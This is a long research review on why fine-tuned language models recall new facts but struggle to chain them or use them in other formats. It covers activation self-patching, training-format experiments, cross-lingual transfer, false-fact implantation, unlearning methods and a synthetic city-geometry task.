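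After fine-tuning on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6 percent of them but answered only 12.4 percent of the chaining questions. The other five models scored between 7.8 and 18.2 percent on chaining. On the academic facts, all six scored between 4.6 and 8.2 percent. The models did much better on intersection questions, scoring 77 to 87 percent on the biomedical facts and even higher on the academic facts. But these scores don't show that the models combined facts, because ALB is the trained answer for each drug separately, so a model that ignored one of the drugs could still answer correctly.

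To measure the lag between recalling facts and chaining them, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model for each question, using only the facts behind that question. When they trained just a small set of added weights, Qwen-2.5-3B recalled the facts after about 11 epochs. After 30 epochs it had answered 32 percent of the chaining questions correctly, and it took about 17 epochs to do so on the ones it got right. When they trained all the weights, it answered 61 percent correctly, and the lag fell from six epochs to two.

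These scores may overstate the model's ability. After 30 epochs of training on two answers, IGFBP3 and mecasermin, it would be right half the time if it repeated one of them at random. This shortcut helps less when the model has learned many facts, and the gap persists in those tests. Whether Qwen-2.5-3B learned 100 facts or 10,000, it correctly answered between 8 and 18 percent of the chaining questions.

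### Copying a state to another layer

Dai and colleagues propose that the model has the information it needs, but in layers where its reasoning can't use it. They test this with *self-patching*, a kind of activation patching in which the copied hidden state comes from the same model reading the same question. For the question about the embryo, it works as follows:

1. Run the question through the fine-tuned model and save the hidden state at the word "embryo" after every layer.
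2. Run the question again, but at layer *t* replace the state at "embryo" with the one saved at layer *s*, so that **h***t* ← **h***s*.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, and enter the results in a grid with a row for each *s* and a column for each *t*.

On the diagonal of the grid, *s* and *t* are the same layer, so the swap changes nothing and the cell shows the model's normal answer. A success off the diagonal means the model would have answered correctly if layer *t* had held what layer *s* held. For example, if the state at layer 20 contains useful information about the embryo that was missing at layer 12, copying that state back to layer 12 makes the information available to the layers after it.

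The researchers made such grids throughout training. Before the model had memorised the facts, almost no swap helped. Around the time it memorised them, swaps away from the diagonal began to succeed. In runs where the model later learned to chain the facts, the successful region grew until it reached the diagonal. In the other runs, it stopped short. At the moment of memorisation in the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one swap fully restored the answer in 73 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 63 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. Without a swap, Llama could then answer only 12 percent of these questions and Qwen only 5 percent. Dai and colleagues think the spread stops because a model that already recalls its facts has almost no error left to learn from.

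At the end of training on 1,000 facts, they counted how many chaining questions at least one swap could answer:

| Model | Biomedical, no swap | Biomedical, best swap | Academic, no swap | Academic, best swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
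| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

The most effective swaps put a state into the middle layers. Many of those states came from late layers, as the hypothesis predicts, but others came from early layers and so can't contain anything that later layers computed. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in both early and late layers. The early state might instead help by undoing some of the processing in between, in which case it would not need to hold the missing fact.

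### Hundreds of attempts per question

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, which gives 756 pairs of different layers, and the researchers counted a question as recovered if a swap using any of these pairs produced the right answer. The swap itself adds no information about the answer, but the researchers had to know the answer to pick the swap that worked. The 50.4 percent is therefore an upper limit on what a single swap at this word could achieve, and a user who didn't know the answer couldn't reach it this way.

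With so many attempts, some swaps might succeed by chance. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the hidden state of an entity from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 12.4 to 19.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent when the states came from the same question. But they copied each unrelated state only into the layer it came from, so the control had 28 attempts per question instead of 756. A fair comparison would try unrelated states in every pair of layers, which might narrow the gap.

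Two other checks make chance an unlikely explanation. In single-question runs that had failed at chaining, swaps at the entity's name recovered 64.1 percent of the answers, compared with 13.6 percent for swaps at a random position. The researchers also took the entity's state from the training question, "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?", and inserted it into the chaining question. Mostly the same layer pairs worked as before, with a correlation of 0.80 across the grid. The useful state evidently forms when the model reads the original fact and does not depend on anything peculiar to the new question.

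When asked to reason in two written steps, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 39.0 percent of the chaining questions correctly. The best swap did better, but with written reasoning the model had only one attempt and no help from the answer key. The prompt may also have been a poor test of reasoning. It lowered accuracy on intersection questions from 77.4 to 39.8 percent, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model left out the label "Answer:". The models of Balesni and colleagues, which had seen examples of written reasoning in training, did much better with it.

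Even when the swap could use any pair of layers, 49.6 percent of the biomedical questions and 69.0 percent of the academic ones remained unanswered. The swaps fixed 43 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's biomedical failures and 26 percent of its academic failures. Dai and colleagues note that a fact may be spread over several positions, so moving the state at one name could miss part of it. The remaining failures could also have a different cause.

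### Training the layers to agree

A practical remedy can't depend on knowing the answer, so Dai and colleagues chose one pair of layers for each model and changed the training instead. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L(answer) + λ |**h***t* − **h***s*|² / |**h***s*|².

Here **h***t* is the state at the entity's name halfway through the model, **h***s* is the state three quarters of the way through, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats **h***s* as fixed, so the penalty pulls the middle state towards the later one. Training still uses only single facts, and the model needs no swaps afterwards.

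Chaining accuracy rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-3B. It rose by about two percentage points in the two small Llama models. Recall of the facts remained close to perfect. Applying the penalty to the words just before the entity didn't help, so the position matters. The gains were a small part of what the best swaps suggested was possible.

One preliminary result fits the explanation badly. Pulling layer 11 of Qwen-2.5-3B towards layer 18 gave 15.3 percent, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9 percent. If the benefit came from moving a fact from a late layer to a middle one, the reverse direction should not have worked as well. Perhaps it helps when the two layers represent the entity similarly, whichever layer is pulled towards the other. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 badly damaged recall, so this does not work for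 every pair of layers.

Shi tried the method on a different problem. Fine-tuning replaces a known fact with a false one, such as a new citizenship for a real person, while the model learned the second fact in pretraining. The method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on any of three models, and did worse on Llama-3-8B (11 percent against 30). It also made the model forget many related facts.

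### Where the fact has to be

There is better evidence that location matters in work on successful cases. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, asked how a pretrained model manages to use a fact it has just learned. They divide the work among three groups of components, which together form an *extractive structure*:

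- *Informative* components store the new fact as changes in their weights.
- *Upstream* components process the question into a form that retrieves the fact.
- *Downstream* components turn the retrieved fact into an answer.

If a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to say what language people speak in John Doe's city, the upstream components pick out John Doe, the informative ones supply Tokyo, and the downstream ones supply Japanese. The researchers identify each group by intervening on the model. For a component *C*, for example, the informative score is

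*I*(*C*) = *R*(original model with *C*'s fine-tuned weights) − *R*(original model),

where *R* can be the log-probability of the right answer. A high score means that the weight changes in *C* alone already help the model answer the two-step question.

In OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, the location of the informative components depended on whether the new fact was the first or second step of the question. When it was the first step, as with John Doe's city, the components were mainly in the early and middle layers, at the person's name. When it was the second step, they were in the late layers, at the end of the question. For example, the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and then has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

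To test this, Feng and colleagues froze some of the layers during fine-tuning. They scored the model by the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best and a model without fine-tuning scored above 9:

| Layers frozen | New fact itself | Two-step question, new fact first | Two-step question, new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
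| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in every case, but the questions it could use them to answer depended on which layers had learned them. This is the clearest evidence that a model can store a fact where it can't use it for some tasks. How often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning is less clear, because the model did well on both kinds of question when no layers were frozen. The results also depended on the learning rate, and the researchers used the settings at which the model combined the facts most reliably.

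Balesni and colleagues had already tried to solve the problem by controlling which layers learned each fact. They trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on facts about spouses and layers 12 to 24 on facts about birthplaces, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order. It still did no better than chance. Location may still explain the failure, because Feng and colleagues found that OLMo could use a new fact as the second step only if its last eight layers had learned it. If Llama works similarly, the birthplaces were still in the wrong layers.

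### The form of the bridge

Shi argues that ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to output the new fact, but not to represent the bridge entity as the second step requires. In one example, a model learns that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, it outputs "Latvia".

To test the explanation, Shi had the original model read "This is about Latvia" and saved its hidden state at "Latvia". Inserting this state into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model, at the end of the phrase that describes her country, supplies the bridge entity in the form it has when the model reads its name. On 213 such questions, these swaps raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20 percent. The second step therefore works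 if it receives the right input. However, these swaps supply the bridge entity from outside, unlike the best swaps of Dai and colleagues, so they don't show that the fine-tuned model had already worked it out.

Shi then added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulls the state for "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" towards the saved state for "Latvia". Another term keeps the states for other people's countries unchanged. Accuracy rose from 30 to 71 percent, above the original model's 54 percent on the same chains with its real facts. Pulling the state instead towards the vector that makes the model output the word "Latvia" gave no improvement. On the test by Balesni and colleagues with one invented fact, the method raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17 to 49 percent. The score was 67 percent when the question named the bridge entity.

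Location still matters in this account, because in the original model an entity inserted in a late layer arrived too late for the second step to use it. But the account explains why moving a state between layers might help only some of the time, since the state also needs the right form. Shi's experiments always use a bridge entity that the model knows well and, in the cases that fail, a second fact from pretraining, so they don't explain why models do so much worse when the second fact is also new.

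### Practice at the second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They used 95 percent of the facts to build two-step training questions and showed the model the other 5 percent only as single facts. The model eventually answered new two-step questions whose first fact it had seen only on its own, as long as the second fact had been used in a two-step training question. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

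The model seems to fail because single facts teach its upper layers very little. When it reads "Hay" and "birthplace", its lower layers can find Showing, and its upper layers only have to turn that result into a word. In the question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they have not learned to do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the same four layers twice, so the layers that had learned the single facts could also perform the second step. Accuracy with an unpractised second fact rose to 97 percent when the first fact was practised and to 84 percent when it was not.

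This would explain the contrast Balesni and colleagues found. Pretraining has probably given a model many chances to use what it knows about Scala as a second step, but it has never had to use Hay's birthplace that way.

It also helps reconcile two findings about whether practice carries over to new facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on invented biographies in which each person had a friend and an enemy. For people who had never appeared in a two-step statement, the models recalled up to 97 percent of single facts but correctly answered only 1 or 2 percent of two-step questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Training on two-step statements about other people didn't help. But these people's friends had also been left out of the two-step statements, so the models had never seen a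 fact about those friends used as a second step.

Feng and colleagues did find that practice carried over to new facts. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that if Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". After training on such facts and their implications, a model that learned a new "dax" fact could often infer the matching "wug" sentence. The new facts used new names with the same cities, so the model had already practised the step from Tokyo to the tiger.

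Models also did much better on new names when they saw the facts before the implications, or mixed with them, than when they saw all the implications first, even though all the models learned the training sentences. Feng and colleagues reason that a model can learn to derive an implication from a fact only if it has already stored the fact, and that otherwise it has to memorise the implication separately.

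They checked this by transferring what the model had learned from the implications to another copy:

**W**(new) = **W**(other facts) + [**W**(facts, then implications) − **W**(facts)].

Each **W** is all of a model's weights after the training in brackets. The "other facts" put the same people in different cities. Adding the weight difference improved the average rank of the implications of those other facts from 9.13 to 1.13. A difference learned from implications alone improved it only to 8.38. The transferred weights therefore contained a way of using facts, as well as some memorised answers.

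But practice can't be the whole explanation. The new fact about the mayor of Tokyo had never served as a second step, yet OLMo ranked the right mayor near the top. Ranking a name highly among a few options is easier than producing it, but OLMo still did far better than chance, and Zhang and colleagues' small models showed no similar result.

Ordinary pretraining develops some ability to answer two-step questions at once, but slowly. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Allen-Zhu tested this with simple questions about birth years. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent accuracy. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came with the question.

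Running a model's layers twice may not be enough for it to combine two memorised facts when it is trained to predict every token, as language models normally are. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed models that pass the bridge entity, which links the two facts, to a second run of the layers as an input word. When training covered only the answers, two of the three versions answered nearly all questions with an unpractised bridge entity. When those two had to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

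## Which training makes a fact usable in new formats

In most of the failures described so far, the model's training text presented the facts in only one form or role. Developers who want a model to use new facts more widely can choose its training text, and several groups have tested which text works best.

### Training formats against test formats

Companies often fine-tune a model to write in a certain style, and this usually works, but fine-tuning has a much worse reputation for teaching facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, reproduced both results with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained copies of it on chats in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and a second model matched 96.3 percent of the replies to the right tone. They trained other copies on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after Gemini's original training data ended.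 These copies correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about the articles.

The tone experiment teaches the model one thing, in the same kind of chat that the test uses, whereas the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and the test asks for them in another form. To find out which of these differences mattered, Zhao and colleagues ran nearly 4,000 further experiments on two Gemini 1.5 models. They invented facts about real and fictional people, companies, plants and animals, and presented them as question-and-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles or examples of step-by-step reasoning. Every fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. They then gave each trained model six kinds of test, using only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its input.

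Models generally did best when the test resembled the training text, but those trained on question-and-answer pairs filled gaps in Wikipedia-style articles better than those trained on such articles. Models trained on the articles scored fairly low on every kind of test, especially on direct questions.

One of the training articles, about a shrub in the Khingan mountains, suggests why. It has more than a dozen numbers in two paragraphs, and the number of valleys where the shrub grows comes after its altitude, the rainfall and the temperature. As with the invented biographies, a model can learn to predict such a number from the text before it without linking it to the shrub's name. Zhao and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind. In a question-and-answer pair, only the name and the property come before the number, so the model has to link the number to them.

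Models scored low on reasoning questions after every kind of training, even when they could state the facts if asked directly. Training on worked examples of reasoning helped most, but it left the models worse at direct questions. The wording of the reasoning questions may cause some of the difficulty. One example asks how many members of parliament a High Commissioner to Australia might aim to meet in a four-year term, and the relevant fact is that an invented diplomat, Brenton Browder, met 107. A model can hardly overlook that fact when it is in the input, but a model working from memory has to recall Browder unprompted.

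Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and the wrong numbers were usually about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text per fact stayed the same. It made little difference whether the facts were about something real, something fictional or the character the model was supposed to play.

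Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, tested a smaller grid of training formats and question types, using 126 facts about world events of 2024. They fine-tuned five models on the facts, written as questions with answers, sentences with a blank, translations from French into English, or conversions of a sentence into JSON, a structured data format. They then asked reworded direct questions and questions that applied the facts in a wider context. Each cell shows the share of direct questions the model answered correctly, then the share of applied questions.

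| Model | Questions | Blanks | Translation | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% / 24% | 21% / 12% | 14% / 12% | 7% / 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% / 30% | 40% / 19% | 12% / 12% | 29% / 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% / 23% | 36% / 24% | 22% / 9% | 17% / 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 56% / 24% | 35% / 8% | 20% / 19% | 25% / 23% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45% / 21% | 40% / 14% | 14% / 9% | 23% / 19% |

Without fine-tuning, most scores were between 5 and 10 percent, so translation taught the models very little. Jan and colleagues conclude that a model retains more from tasks that demand comprehension. A simpler explanation is that the input in the translation and JSON tasks already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right output without storing it. The model has to supply the missing information from its weights when it answers a question or fills in a blank.

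Models trained on questions lost at least half of their score when they had to apply the facts. This agrees with the low reasoning scores in the Gemini experiments, although the scores may have dropped just because the applied questions were harder.

### One sentence repeated or many examples

Neither grid isolates the effect of variety. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models invented facts in two ways. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, drew a consequence from it, or contrasted it with what people normally believe.

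One of the facts was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions required only recall of this fact. An application question was how to turn solid zorvathine into a liquid. A composition question was whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which also requires knowing that liquid nitrogen is very cold. A counterfactual question was how zorvathine's response to cooling differs from an ordinary metal's.

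O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. For example, answering the question about the vessel with "zorvathine melts below −10 °C" would pass only the lenient grading. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Training on varied examples also led to higher strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions.

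Training eight times longer on the same statement gave no consistent improvement on those three types of question. The varied examples might have helped by giving away the conclusions needed for the test, so the researchers also trained models on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

They then taught a model twenty facts one after another and asked about the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1 percent when the model had learned each fact from a repeated statement and 46 percent when it had learned each from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent. In another experiment, they separately varied how the model learned one fact and how it learned the next ten. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the model had learned the other ten.

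| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the first fact depended on how it learned the later facts, and hardly at all on how it had learned the first.

### Why variety might help

Repetition may teach a habit as well as a fact, which would explain the last result. A model that has practised only one sentence may learn to give that sentence whatever the question. Its answers would pass lenient grading but not strict grading, and the next repeated sentence would then replace the first. Consistent with this, 68.8 percent of the wrong answers about repeated facts that the model could no longer use at all contained content from a fact it had learned later. Yet a median of 69 percent of the increase in log-probability that the old statements had gained when the model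 learned them remained. Later training may therefore have made these facts hard to retrieve without erasing them, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could still recover them.

A second explanation is that the model learns which words occur together instead of the fact. If "zorvathine", "melts" and "cooled" always appear in the same sentence, each word helps to predict the next, and the model can recite the sentence without learning what causes what. When the wording and order vary, these cues become unreliable, but the relation between the metal and the temperature stays the same. Training on the biographies with a fixed sentence order led to a similar failure.

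Varied examples also let a model practice several forms of request. In the capitals experiment, such practice helped even when it involved other facts. This could explain better answers to reworded questions, but why it would help with the vessel of liquid nitrogen is less clear.

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes to the weights could also account for part of the difference in retention between varied examples and a repeated sentence. In the same number of training steps, the repeated sentence changed the weights more, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples still lowered its average score on unrelated tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

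### Two languages as two formats

A model may learn a fact in English and be unable to use it in Greek, much as it may learn a fact in a sentence and be unable to use it in a list. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They trained models with about two million parameters from scratch on two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates for saying where and when a person was born or died, with the same names, cities and years in both. The models saw some facts in both languages and others in only one, and were then tested on the single-language facts in the other language.

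The models recalled more than 99 percent of these facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent, depending on the training data. To see whether a model represented a fact in the same way in both languages, Blum and colleagues compared its hidden states just before the answer:

U = average of sim(*X*, *Y*) / sim(*X*, *X*).

Here *X* and *Y* are the hidden states for the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If U is near 1, the language makes little difference to the hidden state. The correlation between U and accuracy across languages was 0.97, and early in training U already predicted which models would succeed.

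Blum and colleagues found that models formed separate representations when the language was informative and extractable. A language is informative if it helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. It is extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet. The model then learns to use the language as a clue before it has learned the facts, and its hidden states separate by language.

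Models transferred more facts between languages when the language of a text was less informative about the facts or harder to recognise. To make the language less informative, researchers added new facts until each city and year appeared equally often in both languages. Models trained on these data transferred more facts than models given the same number of additional facts that worsened the imbalance. To make the language harder to recognise, the researchers had models read text letter by letter instead of word by word, which also improved transfer. Writing one of the languages in capitals made it easier to recognise and lowered transfer again. Training on ten times as many facts or for ten times as long did not help.

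Since these languages have no grammar, the result may apply equally well to two formats within one language. Quiz questions look different from encyclopedia articles and may also tend to cover different subjects. A model might then represent their facts separately for the same reason. This is an extrapolation, but it would help explain why more training on a single format does so little to make facts usable in others.

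Large models seem to share part of the process of recalling a fact across languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) concludes that a model represents the subject and the relation in a form that works across languages, but extracts the answer in a language-specific way. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also finds a shared representation that becomes language-specific in the final layers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that recall in OLMo-7B depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training data, whatever the language. But it also finds that the model could recall some rare facts in other languages because it had learned them in English.

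Blum and colleagues tested their idea on four open models and found that a model's answers were more consistent between English and another language when the two shared more vocabulary (the correlation averaged 0.69). This fits their explanation, though languages that share vocabulary are often similar in other ways. Their explanation also fits the poor transfer from English to Persian in Oji and colleagues' experiments, since the two languages use different scripts.

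### Implanting a false fact

False facts are a harder test, because each has to replace a fact the model may already use in many tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

They wanted to measure how deeply a model believes such a fact, meaning how closely the fact behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Their first measure, generality, is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. The second, robustness, is whether the model sticks to the fact when someone challenges the model or tells it to think again. The third is whether the model's hidden states for the false fact resemble those for true statements.

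The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. First, they stated it persuasively in the prompt. Second, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association, such as that between cakes and 350 °F, with another. Third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, which another model had written as if the fact were true.

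The tests of generality included writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts implanted through prompting or synthetic documents usually carried over to these tasks, although the most blatantly false ones did so less well in practical tasks such as the code. AlphaEdit failed because it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, and making more edits with different wordings did not consistently help. The comparison was not entirely fair to AlphaEdit, which replaces short associations, because these facts came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to divide into single claims.

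Prompting failed the robustness test because models often abandoned the implanted fact when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the fact unless it was obviously false. On the third measure, an ordinary linear probe for truth classified most implanted facts as true after either method. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, could still identify all but the most plausible falsehoods. These had left a detectable trace in the model, which it may or may not use.

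Slocum and colleagues also varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. The least diverse set contained only paraphrases of a single description, while the most diverse came from many different writing prompts. Paraphrases were enough for the model to state the fact when asked directly, and greater diversity hardly changed those answers. But it substantially improved generality, meaning how widely the model used the fact.

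This seems to conflict with O'Neill's finding that restatements and simple questions were enough to close most of the gap. But O'Neill's questions mention zorvathine and are usually one step of reasoning from the fact, while a question about a bakery's maintenance budget need not mention cakes or temperatures. The kind of training text seems to matter more when the use is further from the fact.

Synthetic documents worked well, while article-style text did poorly in the Gemini experiments. The main difference is probably the amount of text. Forty thousand documents of about 500 tokens each contain about 20 million tokens on one fact and its background, whereas Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. Implanted facts typically started to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but even 2,000 documents contain hundreds of times more text than Zhao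 and colleagues used per fact.

Writing 40,000 documents about one fact cost about $80 with the model the researchers mostly used. To avoid this cost for every new fact, Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document's fact appeared in a marked field of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in that field and counted how often the model used it without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

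The original model scored so low mainly because its answers named the source of the fact when they went along with it. Training therefore largely made the model more likely to treat information in the prompt as its own knowledge. For most kinds of fact, the trained model was nearly as good at working out consequences and making estimates as one trained on documents about that particular fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged. The fact was in the prompt throughout, so this training does not solve the problem of getting it into the weights in a usable form.

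### Removing a fact from one format

If training can make a fact available in one format but not another, attempts to remove a fact may also work in only some formats. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. Two of their methods trained the model to refuse questions about the person, and one of these also penalised the right answers. Two others lowered the probability of text about the person.

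Ye and colleagues proposed a fifth method, which changes how the model represents the name. They alter one layer so that its output at "Stephen King" becomes

**v**(new) = **v**(King) + **h**(Trump) − **h**(King),

where **v** is that layer's contribution to the hidden state **h**. The later layers then receive something close to the state for Donald Trump and recall facts about the wrong person.

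The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. In the last column, the model had to spell out its answer letter by letter.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Refusals, with right answers penalised | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
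| Suppressing text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Suppressing text, more stable version | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Redirecting the name | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

After refusal training, the model was much less likely to answer a direct question correctly, but it chose the right option in multiple choice almost as often as before. Guessing doesn't explain this, because correcting for chance with four options would only raise the 6 percent drop in multiple-choice accuracy to about 9 percent. Suppressing text worked better on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model has to produce the words that training had made less likely, than on multiple choice, where it only has to produce a letter such as A.

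Refusal training also reduced the probability of right answers to direct questions about unrelated facts by 48 percent, so much of the apparent forgetting came from the model learning to refuse direct questions. Redirecting the name reduced that probability by only 3 percent and was the most effective method in every format. The model still gave the right multiple-choice option an average probability of 54 percent afterwards, down from 71 percent.

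Editing a fact may also leave enough in the model's weights to produce the old answer, even though the model now gives the new one. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Holmov and colleagues in which masking less than 10 percent of the edited weights undid more than 70 percent of edits that the researchers had not used to choose the mask.

### Uses that nobody wrote for

Training on varied text has the best evidence of any remedy here, but the developer has to choose which kinds of text to include. In the Gemini experiments, worked examples of reasoning were the best training for reasoning questions, and question-and-answer pairs were the best for direct questions. Even the capitals model trained on five forms of request did poorly on requests that resembled none of them. A developer can write training text for the uses they expect, but can't anticipate every question a user might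 ask. Retrieving old training documents when a question arrives would mean the developer doesn't have to make that choice in advance, provided the system can find the right document.

The problem is worse for unlearning because someone seeking the forbidden information can choose the format after the developer has finished. Ye and colleagues therefore argue for changing what all formats have in common, but their own method shows how hard this common element is to find.

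A developer doesn't have to foresee every use of a fact, since O'Neill's models could apply facts that they had practised only recalling and restating. But it is hard to predict how widely a fact will carry over to other tasks. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and it affected their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed a model a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as the error.

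## Seven geometric tasks on one map of cities

Developers would have less need to write varied training text if all of a model's tasks used the same representation. A fact learned through any task would change that representation, so the other tasks could use the fact too. Park (2026) tested this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* with small models that answer geometry questions about cities. The setting resembles the two imagined networks in the first section, one that stored coordinates and one that memorised distances.

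### Cities without coordinates

The world in this experiment is a list of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park placed them on a flat map, with ten units to each degree of longitude or latitude, and named each city with a random number between 0 and 9999. A program then used the map to write a million questions with answers for each of seven tasks:

| Task | What the model has to give | Example |
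|---|---|---|
| Distance | The distance between two cities | dist(c_865,c_4879)=769 |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | triarea(c_1234,c_5678,c_9012)=45823 |
| Angle | An angle formed by three cities, in degrees | angle(c_2345,c_6789,c_123)=97 |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another | compass(c_1234,c_5678)=NE |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | inside(c_9012;c_3456,…)=FALSE |
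| Perimeter | The length of the outline of several cities | perimeter(c_4567,c_8901,…)=2856 |
| Crossing | Whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross | cross(c_2345,c_6789;c_123,c_4567)=TRUE |

The models have six layers and 128 numbers in each hidden state. They read these lines one character at a time and learn to predict the next character. The lines contain no coordinates or maps, and the cities are numbered at random, so city 1234 is usually nowhere near city 1235. A model also could not memorise every distance from the training data, because 5,075 cities form about 12.9 million pairs and the data include at most a million of them.

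This design lets Park change the world, the tasks and the model separately. For example, Park can add a city without changing how distance is defined, or train two models on the same cities with different tasks. In ordinary text, nobody can separate the facts from the ways writers happened to use them.

### What one task leaves in the model

Park first trained models on one task each and plotted how they represented the cities. The plots use principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. After training on distances, the cities lay along thin threads. Angles and perimeters often produced a broad surface, and triangle areas an arc. Compass directions produced regional clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. The details differed between training runs, but the type of shape depended on the task. In the runs Park followed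 over time, the shape formed in roughly the first 15 percent of training and then hardly changed, although the answers continued to improve.

The model trained only to judge whether lines cross stayed close to chance. It learned the task when its training also included any one of the other tasks.

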